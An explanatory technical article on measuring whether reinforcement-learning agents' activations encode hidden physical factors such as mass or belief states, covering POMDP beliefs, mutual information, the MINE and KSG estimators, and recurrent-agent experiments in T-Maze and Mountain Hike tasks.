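# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents represent hidden physical factors, using mutual information estimators

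## Hidden physical factors, agents' representations and mutual information

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts a neural network so that later actions earn more reward. The trained network can steer a robot or win a game while its builders have little idea what it has learned about the world. It might encode how heavy an object is, or it might only have learned movements that happen to work.

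To test whether an agent represents a hidden factor such as mass, researchers examine its network's activations, the numbers the network's units produce while the agent acts. If the environment is a simulator, they also know the true mass at every moment and can estimate how much information the activations contain about it. They often use mutual information (MI), which measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

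### A ball whose mass no image shows

Suppose an agent has to push a ball across flat ground to a goal. The ground is sandy in some places and smooth in others, so friction varies, and the agent can see which is which. The ball's mass changes from one episode (one attempt at the task) to the next, but its appearance doesn't reveal its mass. *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)* (Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator with a similar task.

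The factors of this environment are position, velocity, mass and friction, physical quantities whose true values the simulator stores. Together they make up the state. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which here is an image taken from above. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into an action. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

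When observations leave out part of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines one by its sets of states, actions and observations plus three functions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state already includes anything that matters about the past, but the agent can't see the state.

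An agent that has only one shot at pushing a ball so that it stops at a goal needs information about the ball's mass. A push of impulse $J$ gives a ball of mass $m$ the speed $J/m$. Friction then slows the sliding ball at the rate $\mu g$ (friction coefficient times gravity), whatever its mass, so it travels a distance of $J^2/(2m^2\mu g)$. To stop the ball at a goal $d$ metres away, the agent has to push with $J = m\sqrt{2\mu g d}$. If the ball is twice as heavy and the agent uses the same push, the ball travels only a quarter of the distance.

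The agent can infer the ball's mass from its motion. After a gentle push, it can compare two successive images to find the ball's speed, $J/m$, and from that the mass. To do this, it needs some memory of the earlier image and of the push. Two options are frame stacking, which feeds the network the last few images at once, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from each step to the next. Whether the agent needs to know about the push depends on how the simulator models friction. Under ordinary sliding friction, light and heavy balls slow at the same rate, so images alone would not reveal the mass. SEGAR's friction rule divides by the mass, so a few images of a ball slowing on visible sand are enough.

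Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a task that requires agents to infer a hidden physical factor, mass. The agent was rewarded for identifying the heaviest of four equal-sized blocks, whose masses were redrawn each episode and unrelated to their appearance. Agents with recurrent memory learned to poke the blocks and respond to how they moved. They answered as soon as they found a heavy block when one was usually clearly heavier than the rest, but mostly poked all four before answering when the masses tended to be closer together.

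### Belief, and what a good agent has to keep

The agent can't determine the ball's mass from one noisy push, but it can form a belief, which is a probability distribution over the current state given everything observed and done so far. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be light or heavy. After a test push, a light ball travels "far" 90% of the time, and a heavy one 10% of the time. If the ball goes far, the belief that it is light rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it goes far again on a second push, the belief rises to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 0.99. If it falls short on the second push, the belief returns to 0.5.

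The mass stays put during an episode, but position and velocity do not, so the general update has to move the old belief forward before weighing the new evidence:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts the state after the action, the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this using four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The agent can see only whether it is on the goal. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It is equally likely to start on any of the other three squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the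 belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, because not seeing the goal after moving east is evidence that the agent is on the easternmost square.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting optimally, which means that once the agent has it, no further detail about past pushes or images would improve the choice of action. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write this as $\mathcal{Q}(\eta,a) = Q(b,a)$. The best return achievable after history $\eta$ and action $a$ depends on the history only through the belief $b$ computed from it. A single best guess is not sufficient in general. The best guess is "light" whether the agent's belief in "light" is 51% or 99%, but at 51% the agent should probably use a push to find out more, and at 99% it should go for the goal.

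The belief is enough for optimal action, but a good agent need not encode all of it. If a second ball sits in a corner and never touches anything, its mass doesn't affect reward. The agent may not need the first ball's mass either. If there is no penalty for pushes or time, it can push gently, look, and push again until the ball arrives, without ever estimating mass. Denil and colleagues chose tasks that depend on the hidden property because otherwise agents have no incentive to learn it. So if a successful agent's activations contain no trace of mass, the first thing to check is whether the task required estimating it.

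*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, under a uniform prior over environments, learning which deterministic policy is optimal provides exactly $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment. This is the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies with $n$ states and $m$ actions. It measures what an outside observer who knows the whole policy learns about the environment, and does not show whether a particular layer of a network contains that information. The paper leaves partially observable environments and near-optimal policies as open questions.

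Some designers try to build a belief into the agent. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque memory of a recurrent network with two explicit parts, one for an estimate and one for its uncertainty. *SkyNet* (2026) keeps an ordinary memory state and shapes it by also training it to predict outcomes, without maintaining a distribution. Designers can call a vector a belief, but whether its values track the true belief still has to be measured.

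### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. If a ball is equally likely to be light or heavy, its mass has an entropy of 1 bit. For two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the entropy is called the binary entropy function, $H_2(p)$ (MacKay, 2003).

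Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning another variable. Write $F$ for the factor and $Z$ for the representation, the vector of activations read from a chosen layer or memory state:

$$I(Z;F) = H(F) - H(F \mid Z)$$

Here $H(F \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the factor that remains, on average, once $Z$ is known. An equivalent definition goes through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum P\log(P/Q)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* define MI as the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals:

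$$I(Z;F) = D(P_{ZF}\,\|\,P_Z P_F) = \sum_{z,f} p(z,f)\log_2\frac{p(z,f)}{p(z)\,p(f)}$$

The joint distribution describes how often representations and factor values occur together. The product of the marginals describes how often they would occur together if they were independent but each kept its own frequencies. A researcher can sample from the joint distribution by pairing each representation with the factor values that held at that moment, and from the product by matching the same representations and factor values at random. If these true and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, the MI is zero.

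Now suppose someone can read "light" or "heavy" off the agent's activations with 90% accuracy for both light and heavy balls. Uncertainty about the ball is 1 bit before the reading and $H_2(0.1)$, about 0.47 bits, afterwards, so the reading provides about 0.53 bits of information. The divergence gives the same value. Each of the two correct combinations has probability 0.45 and each of the two wrong ones has probability 0.05. After shuffling, every combination has probability 0.25, so the divergence is $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits.

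A 10% error rate removes almost half the information, because nobody can tell which readings are wrong. Accuracy can also be misleading if 90% of the balls are heavy, since a reading that is always "heavy" would then be right 90% of the time but carry no information.

The same arithmetic shows how much memory can help. In the test-push example above, the outcome of one push carries 0.53 bits of information about the mass, and the outcomes of two pushes together carry about 0.74. An agent that retains only the latest outcome therefore has less information about the mass than one that combines both, and MI estimates are supposed to detect this kind of difference.

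For continuous factors, the sums become integrals, and the MI is infinite if the representation determines the factor exactly. A finite MI value for a factor such as position therefore reflects noise in the data or the limits of the estimator.

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger point out in *Estimating Mutual Information* that mutual information (MI) is zero only if two variables are strictly independent, while correlation can miss a dependence entirely. For example, if a unit's activation is the square of a ball's velocity, and the ball is equally likely to go left or right, the activation has zero correlation with velocity but reveals the speed perfectly. However, MI is hard to estimate from samples. Their method (KSG) uses distances between nearest neighbours, while Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) trains a neural network to estimate MI.

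Two properties of MI come up repeatedly below. The first is invariance, meaning that applying an invertible transformation to either variable leaves the MI unchanged. As Kraskov and colleagues show, stretching or bending the axes multiplies the joint density and the product of the marginals by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The MI is therefore the same whether mass is measured in grams or kilograms, and rotating the activation vector doesn't change it either.

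In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues gave an agent 27 objects, one for each combination of three masses, three charges and three sizes, and labelled them only with the integers 1 to 27. They distinguish an agent that memorises which predictions earned a reward for which object from one that has worked out that hidden variables exist. Mutual information alone cannot separate these two agents. Each label corresponds to exactly one combination, so a representation that merely copied the label would carry all $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits about mass, charge and size.

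The other property is the data-processing inequality. If $X$ influences $Z$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, because processing $Y$ cannot add information about $X$. The ball's mass affects the network only through the agent's history of observations and actions, so the representation can hold no more information about mass than that history does. The history holds zero bits about mass before the first push and 0.53 bits after one test push, so an agent that scores 0.53 out of a possible 1 after that push has kept all the information available.

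The inequality also applies to anything computed from the representation. A guess at the mass, for example, can carry no more information about the mass than the representation does. If light and heavy balls are equally common and the guess is right 90% of the time, the representation must carry at least 0.53 bits about the mass.

### Collecting the data

The experiments mostly follow one procedure. Researchers train an agent fully or partway, then freeze its network so that the same input always produces the same activations. They run the agent through many episodes, record its representation and the simulator's values for the factors at each sampled time step, and measure how closely the two are related. Hjelm and colleagues, for instance, trained agents until returns levelled off or for a million steps, saved the networks, passed images through the part that turns an image into a vector,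 and compared each vector with the full set of factors behind the image.

Lambrechts and colleagues compared the memory state with the belief computed from the same history, whereas others compare it with the true factor value. The difference matters when the evidence is ambiguous. If the history leaves a mass uncertain, an agent with a perfect belief will look mediocre when compared against the true mass, even though no agent could have done better from that history.

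A simulator makes all this practical. With real objects, someone would have to weigh every ball and measure the friction beneath it at every moment. In a simulator, the mass is a number in the program, so the researcher can read it exactly, remove it from the images, and draw it from a chosen distribution independently of the ball's appearance.

Some care is still necessary because the frozen policy determines which situations enter the data. An agent that always pushes gently, for example, produces no pairs from fast-moving balls. Mass also stays constant within an episode, so a hundred time steps from one episode provide only one value of mass. A later image can also contain some information about mass, even for an agent without memory, because heavy balls tend to lie closer to where they started.

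Researchers disagree about how to use these pairs. Some estimate the mutual information and report it in bits. Others train a critic, an auxiliary network that scores how likely a representation and a set of factor values are to be a true pair. They report how accurately the critic tells true pairs from shuffled ones, where 0.5 is chance. In decoding, researchers train a small model called a probe to predict each factor separately from the frozen representation. In intervention, they alter the activations that seem to encode the ball's mass and check whether the agent then pushes as though the ball were heavier.

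## Measuring encoded information in bits: MINE and nearest-neighbour estimators

The most direct way to use the recorded pairs is to estimate the MI itself. The main reason to do this is that nobody knows in advance how a trained network will encode a factor. One unit's activation might rise steadily with the ball's mass, or the network might encode the mass across fifty units, or it might use one pattern of activations for light balls and an unrelated one for heavy balls. A test for one kind of code can miss the others, whereas MI measures any statistical dependence.

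*Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) gives another reason to estimate MI rather than rely on a significance test. As data accumulate, an MI estimate converges to a measure of how strongly two variables are related. With enough time steps, a significance test will detect a dependence between activations and mass even if it is too weak to matter.

If one activation and a continuous factor such as mass follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation $r$, their MI is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2)$ nats. This gives 0.14 nats for a correlation of 0.5, 0.83 for 0.9 and 1.96 for 0.99. If the activation is the mass plus a little noise, halving the noise's standard deviation adds about one bit.

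### Why histograms fail

The simplest way to estimate MI is to count. To find how much information one activation carries about whether a ball is light or heavy, a researcher can divide the activation's range into bins, count the light and heavy balls in each bin, and put the resulting frequencies into the formula for MI.

The estimate depends on the size of the bins. Ross found that small bins make it too high and large bins make it too low. A size in between gives the right answer, but it is hard to guess. Ross tested two kinds of data set, each with 10,000 points and the same proportions of the discrete values. Bins of about 100 points worked best for one and bins of about 600 for the other, because the continuous variable had a differently shaped distribution. Adaptive bins, which are narrower where there are more data, help but still leave systematic errors, according to Kraskov and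 colleagues.

Binning fails for a whole layer of activations. If the layer has 64 units, even two bins per unit, "low" and "high", make $2^{64}$ cells, or about 18 billion billion. Most of 10,000 recorded vectors would probably have a cell to themselves. Each of these cells contains one vector, from either a light or a heavy ball, so the cell appears to determine the mass exactly. The estimate is then close to the full 1 bit even if the activations have nothing to do with mass. Shuffling the pairs would give almost the same result.

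### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, replaced the cells with a critic network, which gives each pair of a representation $z$ and a factor value $f$ a score $T(z,f)$. Their method, MINE, rests on a bound that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983:

$$I(Z;F) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^{T}]$$

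The first term is the critic's average score on true pairs. The second is the logarithm of the average of the exponentiated scores on shuffled pairs. The bound holds for every critic, so a researcher can search for the critic that maximizes the right-hand side.

The proof is short. Write $p$ for the joint distribution and $q$ for the product of the marginals, and use the critic's scores to reweight $q$:

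$$g(z,f) = \frac{q(z,f)\,e^{T(z,f)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^{T}]}$$

The denominator makes $g$ a probability distribution. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(g/q) = T - \ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^T]$, so the right-hand side of the bound is the average of $\ln(g/q)$ over true pairs. The MI is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over the same pairs. Subtracting the right-hand side from the MI leaves the average of $\ln(p/g)$, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,g)$ and is never negative.

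The gap closes only when $g$ equals $p$, which means that the best critic is

$$T^*(z,f) = \ln\frac{p(z,f)}{q(z,f)} + C$$

This is the log density ratio, which measures how much more common a pair is among true pairs than among shuffled ones. The constant $C$ can take any value, because adding it to every score raises both terms of the bound by the same amount.

In the earlier example, someone can read "light" or "heavy" off the activations with 90% accuracy. Pairs in which the reading agrees with the mass are 1.8 times as common among true pairs as among shuffled ones, and pairs in which it disagrees are 0.2 times as common. The best critic therefore gives $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.59$ to agreeing pairs and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ to the others. The first term is $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 \approx 0.37$ and the second is $\ln 1 = 0$, so the bound is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits as before. A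 critic that gives $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ to agreeing pairs and 0 to the others gives the same bound, since both of its scores are higher by $\ln 5$.

Now suppose the activations encode the mass perfectly, and light and heavy balls are equally common. Let the critic give a score of $a$ to matched pairs and 0 to mismatched ones. All true pairs match, so the first term is $a$. Half of the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the bound is

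$$a - \ln\frac{e^a + 1}{2}$$

At $a = 0$ the critic gives every pair the same score, and the bound is zero. The bound rises to 0.38 nats at $a = 1$ and 0.64 nats at $a = 3$, and approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or 1 bit, as $a$ grows. It never reaches 1 bit because mismatched pairs never occur among the true pairs, so their log density ratio is minus infinity, and a network can only output finite scores.

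Large scores loosen the bound if the code is imperfect. With 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.34 nats at $a = 3$, slightly below its maximum, and falls to $-0.31$ at $a = 10$, because the loss on the 10% of true pairs that disagree outweighs the gain on the rest.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) relied on the same ceiling of 1 bit in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*. Their system learned by watching an expert in a different-looking environment. They used MINE to estimate how much information its representation contained about which of the two environments an image came from, and penalised the representation to keep the estimate below 1 bit. This kept the system from recognising expert behaviour only by the look of the environment.

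### Training the critic

With the agent's network frozen, a researcher trains the critic by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a minibatch, a small random sample of the recorded true pairs.
2. Shuffle the factor values within the minibatch to get the shuffled pairs.
3. Compute the bound from the two sets of scores.
4. Adjust the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises the bound.

Training stops when the bound levels off. Shuffling provides samples for the second expectation because it keeps every representation and factor value but breaks the link between them. Some shuffled pairs still match by chance, as half did in the light-or-heavy example. These matches are correct to include because independent draws would match just as often.

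The minibatch has to contain pairs from different episodes. If all the pairs came from one episode, they would share a single mass, so shuffling would change nothing. The two terms would then use identical pairs, and the bound could not rise above zero.

How the researcher shuffles also determines which quantity the critic estimates. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points this out for rewards based on the MI between an agent's action and the next state. Shuffling across a whole batch measures how much information the current state and action together give about the next state. Isolating the action's contribution requires shuffling only among examples with the same current state. Similarly, a ball's position gives some information about its mass, so a researcher who wants to know whether a representation carries anything more could shuffle masses only among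 time steps when the ball is in about the same place.

### Why the minibatch gradient is biased

The fourth step needs the gradient of the bound, meaning how the bound changes as each of the critic's weights changes. The first term is a plain average, so a minibatch gives the right gradient on average. The second term is the logarithm of an average, and its gradient is a ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^{T}\,\nabla T]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^{T}]}$$

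A minibatch estimates the top and the bottom from the same few pairs. Even if each is right on average, their ratio generally isn't.

The 90% example shows how this misleads training. Suppose the critic scores agreeing pairs $a$ and all others 0, and $a$ has already reached its best value, $\ln 9$. Raising $a$ changes only the scores of agreeing pairs, which make up 90% of the true pairs, so the gradient of the first term is 0.9. The gradient of the second term is $9/(9+1)$, also 0.9, so the two cancel, as they should at a maximum.

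If the second gradient is estimated from a single shuffled pair, the factor $e^T$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The estimate is 1 if the pair agrees and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. The total gradient then averages 0.4, and training keeps pushing $a$ above its best value. With two shuffled pairs, the estimate averages 0.70, and this average gets closer to 0.9 as the minibatch grows.

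Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the denominator with a moving average of $e^T$ over many recent minibatches. In the example, the moving average would be close to the true value of 5, so a single shuffled pair would contribute either $9/5 = 1.8$ or 0, for an average of 0.9. The moving average always lags slightly because the critic changes during training, but a small enough learning rate can make the remaining bias arbitrarily small. The correction improved results throughout their experiments, though it affects only the gradient direction during training, and the final estimate has other errors.

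They also tested a variant, MINE-f, which replaces the second term with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}[e^{T-1}]$. This is a plain average, so its minibatch gradients are unbiased. However, for a given critic, the bound is never higher than the original and is usually lower. For the perfectly encoded mass with $a = 1$, it is 0.32 nats instead of 0.38.

### KSG: counting neighbours

The Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator involves no training. It uses the distance from a point to its neighbours as an indication of the density around that point, because points lie closer together where a distribution is dense.

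KSG sets one distance for each point in the joint space of representations and factors, then uses that distance in both of the separate spaces. Kraskov and colleagues chose this over estimating each of the three entropies separately from nearest-neighbour distances and combining them as $H(Z) + H(F) - H(Z,F)$. A point's third-nearest neighbour, for example, is further away in the joint space than in either space alone, so the three estimates would use different scales and their errors would not cancel.

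Suppose there are $N$ recorded pairs. For each pair $i$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure how far every other pair is from pair $i$, taking the larger of the distance between the representations and the distance between the factor values.
2. Find the $k$-th nearest pair and call its distance $r_i$.
3. Count the other pairs whose representations are closer than $r_i$, ignoring the factor. Call this number $n_z$.
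4. Count the other pairs whose factor values are closer than $r_i$, ignoring the representation. Call this number $n_f$.

The estimate, in nats, is

$$\hat I(Z;F) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_z+1) + \psi(n_f+1) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all the pairs, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

If one replaces $\psi$ with the logarithm, each pair contributes roughly $\ln\frac{kN}{n_z n_f}$. About $k$ pairs are close to pair $i$ in both representation and factor, whereas about $n_z n_f/N$ would be if the two were independent. KSG uses the ratio of these counts to estimate, separately around each point, the same density ratio that MINE's critic learns.

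For example, with $N = 1000$ and $k = 3$, the pair contributes 0.006 nats if 49 representations and 50 factor values lie within the distance $r_i$, and 3.3 nats if only 9 of each do.

A small $k$ makes the estimate noisy, and a large one blurs fine detail. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4 for measuring MI, but a much larger one, up to about half the number of points, for testing only whether any dependence exists. In all their tests with independent variables, the estimate was zero apart from random errors, typically of 0.001 nats or less. They could not prove that this always holds, but the result makes shuffled pairs a useful check, because an estimate clearly above zero on those pairs would mean something is wrong.

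A KSG estimate depends on distances between samples, so rescaling a variable or applying an invertible nonlinear transformation can change the estimate even though the true MI stays the same. Kraskov and colleagues suggest scaling each variable to unit variance and transforming highly skewed distributions to make them more uniform. On one skewed distribution, their method failed on the raw values but gave excellent results after they took logarithms.

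Repeated values are another problem, because neighbour counts become ambiguous when several points have identical coordinates. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, warns that the resulting bias can be significant. Kraskov and colleagues add random noise of around $10^{-10}$ to break ties.

A mass that stays constant for a whole episode remains a problem even with added noise. Time steps from one episode have the same mass and probably similar representations, so they will be each other's nearest neighbours. The KSG estimate of MI could then be high just because the activations encode that episode's layout of sand. Using one time step per episode comes much closer to the independent samples that KSG assumes. With MINE, researchers can instead train the critic on some episodes and evaluate it on others.

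If the factor takes only a few values, such as light and heavy, KSG doesn't apply directly, because "nearest neighbour" has no clear meaning for such a factor. For each ball, Ross's adaptation finds the $k$-th nearest representation among balls of the same mass, then counts how many representations of any mass lie within that distance. Suppose half the balls are light. If the activations carry no information about mass, a light ball's third-nearest light neighbour will be about its sixth-nearest neighbour overall, and the estimate will be close to zero. If the activations separate the masses completely, that neighbour will also be its third-nearest overall, and the estimate will be close to $\ln 2$ nats, or 1 bit.

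### Compressing wide representations first

Nearest-neighbour estimators work poorly with wide representations. Suppose a layer has 256 independent units, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The Euclidean distance between two unrelated activation vectors is then about 23, while two masses scaled the same way rarely differ by more than 4. The representation alone determines which pairs are nearest, and every mass in the data falls within the distance $r_i$. So $n_z + 1$ equals $k$, $n_f + 1$ equals $N$, and the KSG formula gives exactly zero, whatever the activations encode.

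Real activations are usually correlated, so the problem is less extreme. For very high dimensions, Kraskov and colleagues recommend a second version of the formula, which uses a separate distance for each variable.

Researchers can also compress the activations before running KSG. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, so it may discard information about mass if the network encodes mass in a direction with little variation. A random projection replaces the activations with a smaller set of randomly weighted sums, so it favours no direction. The data-processing inequality implies that neither method can add information about the factor. If the MI is lower after compression, the compression discarded some of that information.

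### Choosing between them, and using both

| | MINE | KSG |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | Enough to train a network and test it on separate data | Kraskov and colleagues got good results with fewer than 30 points |
| Wide representations | Takes them directly | Usually needs compression first |
| Choices to make | Size of the critic, learning rate, minibatch size, when to stop | $k$, scaling, method of compression |
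| Repeated runs on the same data | Differ, because training is random | Agree, apart from any added noise or random projection |
| Computing cost | Grows in proportion to samples and dimensions | Grows with the square of the number of samples in the simplest version |

Belghazi and colleagues compared the two methods on Gaussian variables with a known MI. For a pair of single numbers, both methods gave estimates almost identical to the true value. For a pair of 20-dimensional vectors, MINE was much more accurate. Kraskov and colleagues had tested a vector paired with a single number, which is closer to the case of activations and mass. With 50,000 samples, their estimates agreed very well with theory at every dimension they tried. Both tests used Gaussian variables, and a network's activations may be much less regular.

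MINE is the more natural choice when both variables are wide, as when Lambrechts and colleagues compared an agent's memory state with its belief. Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE gets arbitrarily close to the true MI given a large enough critic and enough samples, but "enough" can be a lot. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) gives an error bound for critics with one hidden layer of $k$ units, trained on $n$ samples of $d$-dimensional data. The bound grows in proportion to

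$$d^{1/2}k^{-1/2} + d^{3/2}(\log k)^7\, n^{-1/2}$$

The first part comes from using a small critic, and the second from having limited data. Doubling the number of dimensions requires eight times as many samples to keep the second part the same. This is a worst-case guarantee, so practical results may be much better.

No single estimator is clearly best, so researchers can run several and see whether they agree. *MVP-LAM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robotics model that watches video and produces a "latent action", a short code that summarises what changed between two frames. The paper estimates how much these codes reveal about the robot's actual movements, which were known for the test data. This is the same estimation problem, although the codes don't come from a reinforcement-learning agent and the movements aren't hidden physical factors.

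They used KSG with $k = 5$, after randomly projecting the codes to 256 dimensions because KSG was unstable with wider codes. They also used MINE and reported its bound on data the critic was not trained on, averaging the second term over several shuffles to reduce noise.

Their third method, the Barber-Agakov estimator, trains a decoder instead of a critic. The decoder $q(f \mid z)$ takes the representation and returns a probability distribution over values of the factor. Its accuracy then gives a lower bound:

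$$I(Z;F) \ge H(F) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[\ln q(f \mid z)]$$

If the factor and the decoder's errors are both Gaussian, and the errors have half the standard deviation of the factor, the bound is 1 bit. The entropy $H(F)$ is usually unknown for a continuous factor. Lee and colleagues estimated it by fitting a Gaussian to the movements, which overstates the entropy if the movements aren't Gaussian, so their figure can exceed the true MI.

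The three methods have different biases, so Lee and colleagues did not compare values across them. They checked only whether each method ranked the models in the same order, and all three ranked the new model above the earlier ones. This agreement between nearest neighbours, a critic and a decoder is unlikely to be due to the bias of any one method, but it could be due to something they share, such as the choice of test data.

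To guard against two other explanations, Lee and colleagues shuffled the pairs at test time, which lowered the estimates significantly, and measured the entropy of each model's codes, which was about 14 bits for every model. The new model therefore did not score higher just because its codes were more varied. Removing parts of the training method lowered the KSG estimate from 1.10 to 0.50 in one version and 0.27 in another, and also made a simple linear decoder less accurate.

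However, a code that recorded the camera's viewpoint as well as the robot's movement could score just as high, so they also ran the test in reverse, predicting the codes from the movements. On the main data set, this worked better for their model than for the earlier model it was built on, which suggests that the newer model's codes contained less unrelated information.

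## Recurrent agents whose memory tracks the hidden state

Lambrechts and colleagues used MINE to test whether an agent's memory learns to encode the belief without being given it during training. They trained recurrent networks on tasks small enough that they could compute the belief separately. At intervals during training, they estimated how many bits of information the memory contained about the belief.

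### Why a network trained on reward might compute a belief

The agents learned the Q-function, $\mathcal{Q}(\eta,a)$, which gives the highest discounted return achievable after history $\eta$ and action $a$. The best action is the one with the highest value. The learning algorithm, deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), moves the network's estimate of $\mathcal{Q}(\eta,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(\eta',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

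The network reads the history one step at a time and updates its memory $h$ from the last action and the new observation. The belief $b$ has an update of the same form:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The belief is enough to compute the Q-function, so a network whose update $u$ imitated $f$ would retain everything it needed. But training doesn't force the network to do this, and it could instead keep a full record of its inputs, or only the part of the belief that affects reward.

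Lambrechts and colleagues tried five recurrent cells, each a different design for $u$. The two standard cells, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), use learned gates to control how much of the memory to keep or overwrite. The minimal gated unit (MGU) is a simpler gated design. The bistable recurrent cell (BRC) and a variant, the nBRC, have units that can settle into either of two stable values, which helps them hold information for a long time.

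### A corridor and a mountain

In the T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a crossroads, with treasure either up or down from it. The first observation indicates which. After that, the agent sees only "corridor" at every step until it sees "junction", so it can't see its position or the location of the treasure. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, and bumping into a wall gives −0.1. With a corridor of 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.98, the best possible return is $4 \times 0.98^{50} \approx 1.46$. The researchers also used a 100-step corridor, and a stochastic 50-step version in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step.

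The Mountain Hike is closer to the physical problems described earlier. The agent moves around a two-dimensional map, with some random error in each move, and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is negative, so it should climb quickly and stay on the ridges. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing one of four directions, chosen at random. Its actions are relative to this heading, but it can't observe it. The heading is a hidden factor that stays fixed for the whole episode, like the ball's mass, and the agent has to infer it from how its altitude changes when it moves.

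### How to give a belief to a critic

The critic here scores pairs of a memory state and a belief, instead of a representation and a factor value. In the T-Maze, Bayes' rule gives the belief exactly, as a list of probabilities with one entry per state. The Mountain Hike has infinitely many possible positions, so the researchers approximated the belief with a particle filter, which represents it as a cloud of guesses called particles. After each action and observation, the filter does the following:

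1. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with higher weights.
2. Move each particle according to the simulator's transition rule for that action, including the random error.
3. Weight each particle by how likely the observed altitude would be at its position.

The particle filter gives more weight to particles that fit the altitude readings and copies them, and it tends to drop the others. It requires the simulator's rules, which the agent never receives.

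The order of the particles has no meaning, so the critic should give the same score however someone lists them. Lambrechts and colleagues ensured this with an architecture called Deep Sets:

$$T(h,S) = \mu\Big(h,\; \rho\Big(\sum_{s \in S} \psi(s)\Big)\Big)$$

One small network, $\psi$, processes each particle $s$ separately. The critic sums the outputs, so the order of the particles doesn't matter, and two more networks, $\rho$ and $\mu$, turn that sum and the memory state into a score. If $\psi$ returned a particle's coordinates and their squares, for example, the sums would give the mean and spread of the cloud. In practice, $\psi$ learns whatever summary helps raise the MINE bound.

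For each estimate, they sampled 10,000 pairs at random time steps under the agent's current policy. They trained the critic for 200 passes through these pairs, in batches of 1,024, and computed the final estimate on the same 10,000 pairs. The estimate could therefore be too high if the critic had memorised some of the pairs.

### Memory and return rise together

Estimated MI and return both rose during training on every task. In the 50-step T-Maze, the BRC and nBRC did well on both measures, while the LSTM struggled to earn a high return and had much lower MI. No agent with less than 5 bits of MI reached the maximum return. The 100-step maze had a similar threshold, and the GRU also struggled there. In the stochastic maze, the best agents had at least 4.5 bits. In the Varying Mountain Hike, returns rose sharply as MI increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

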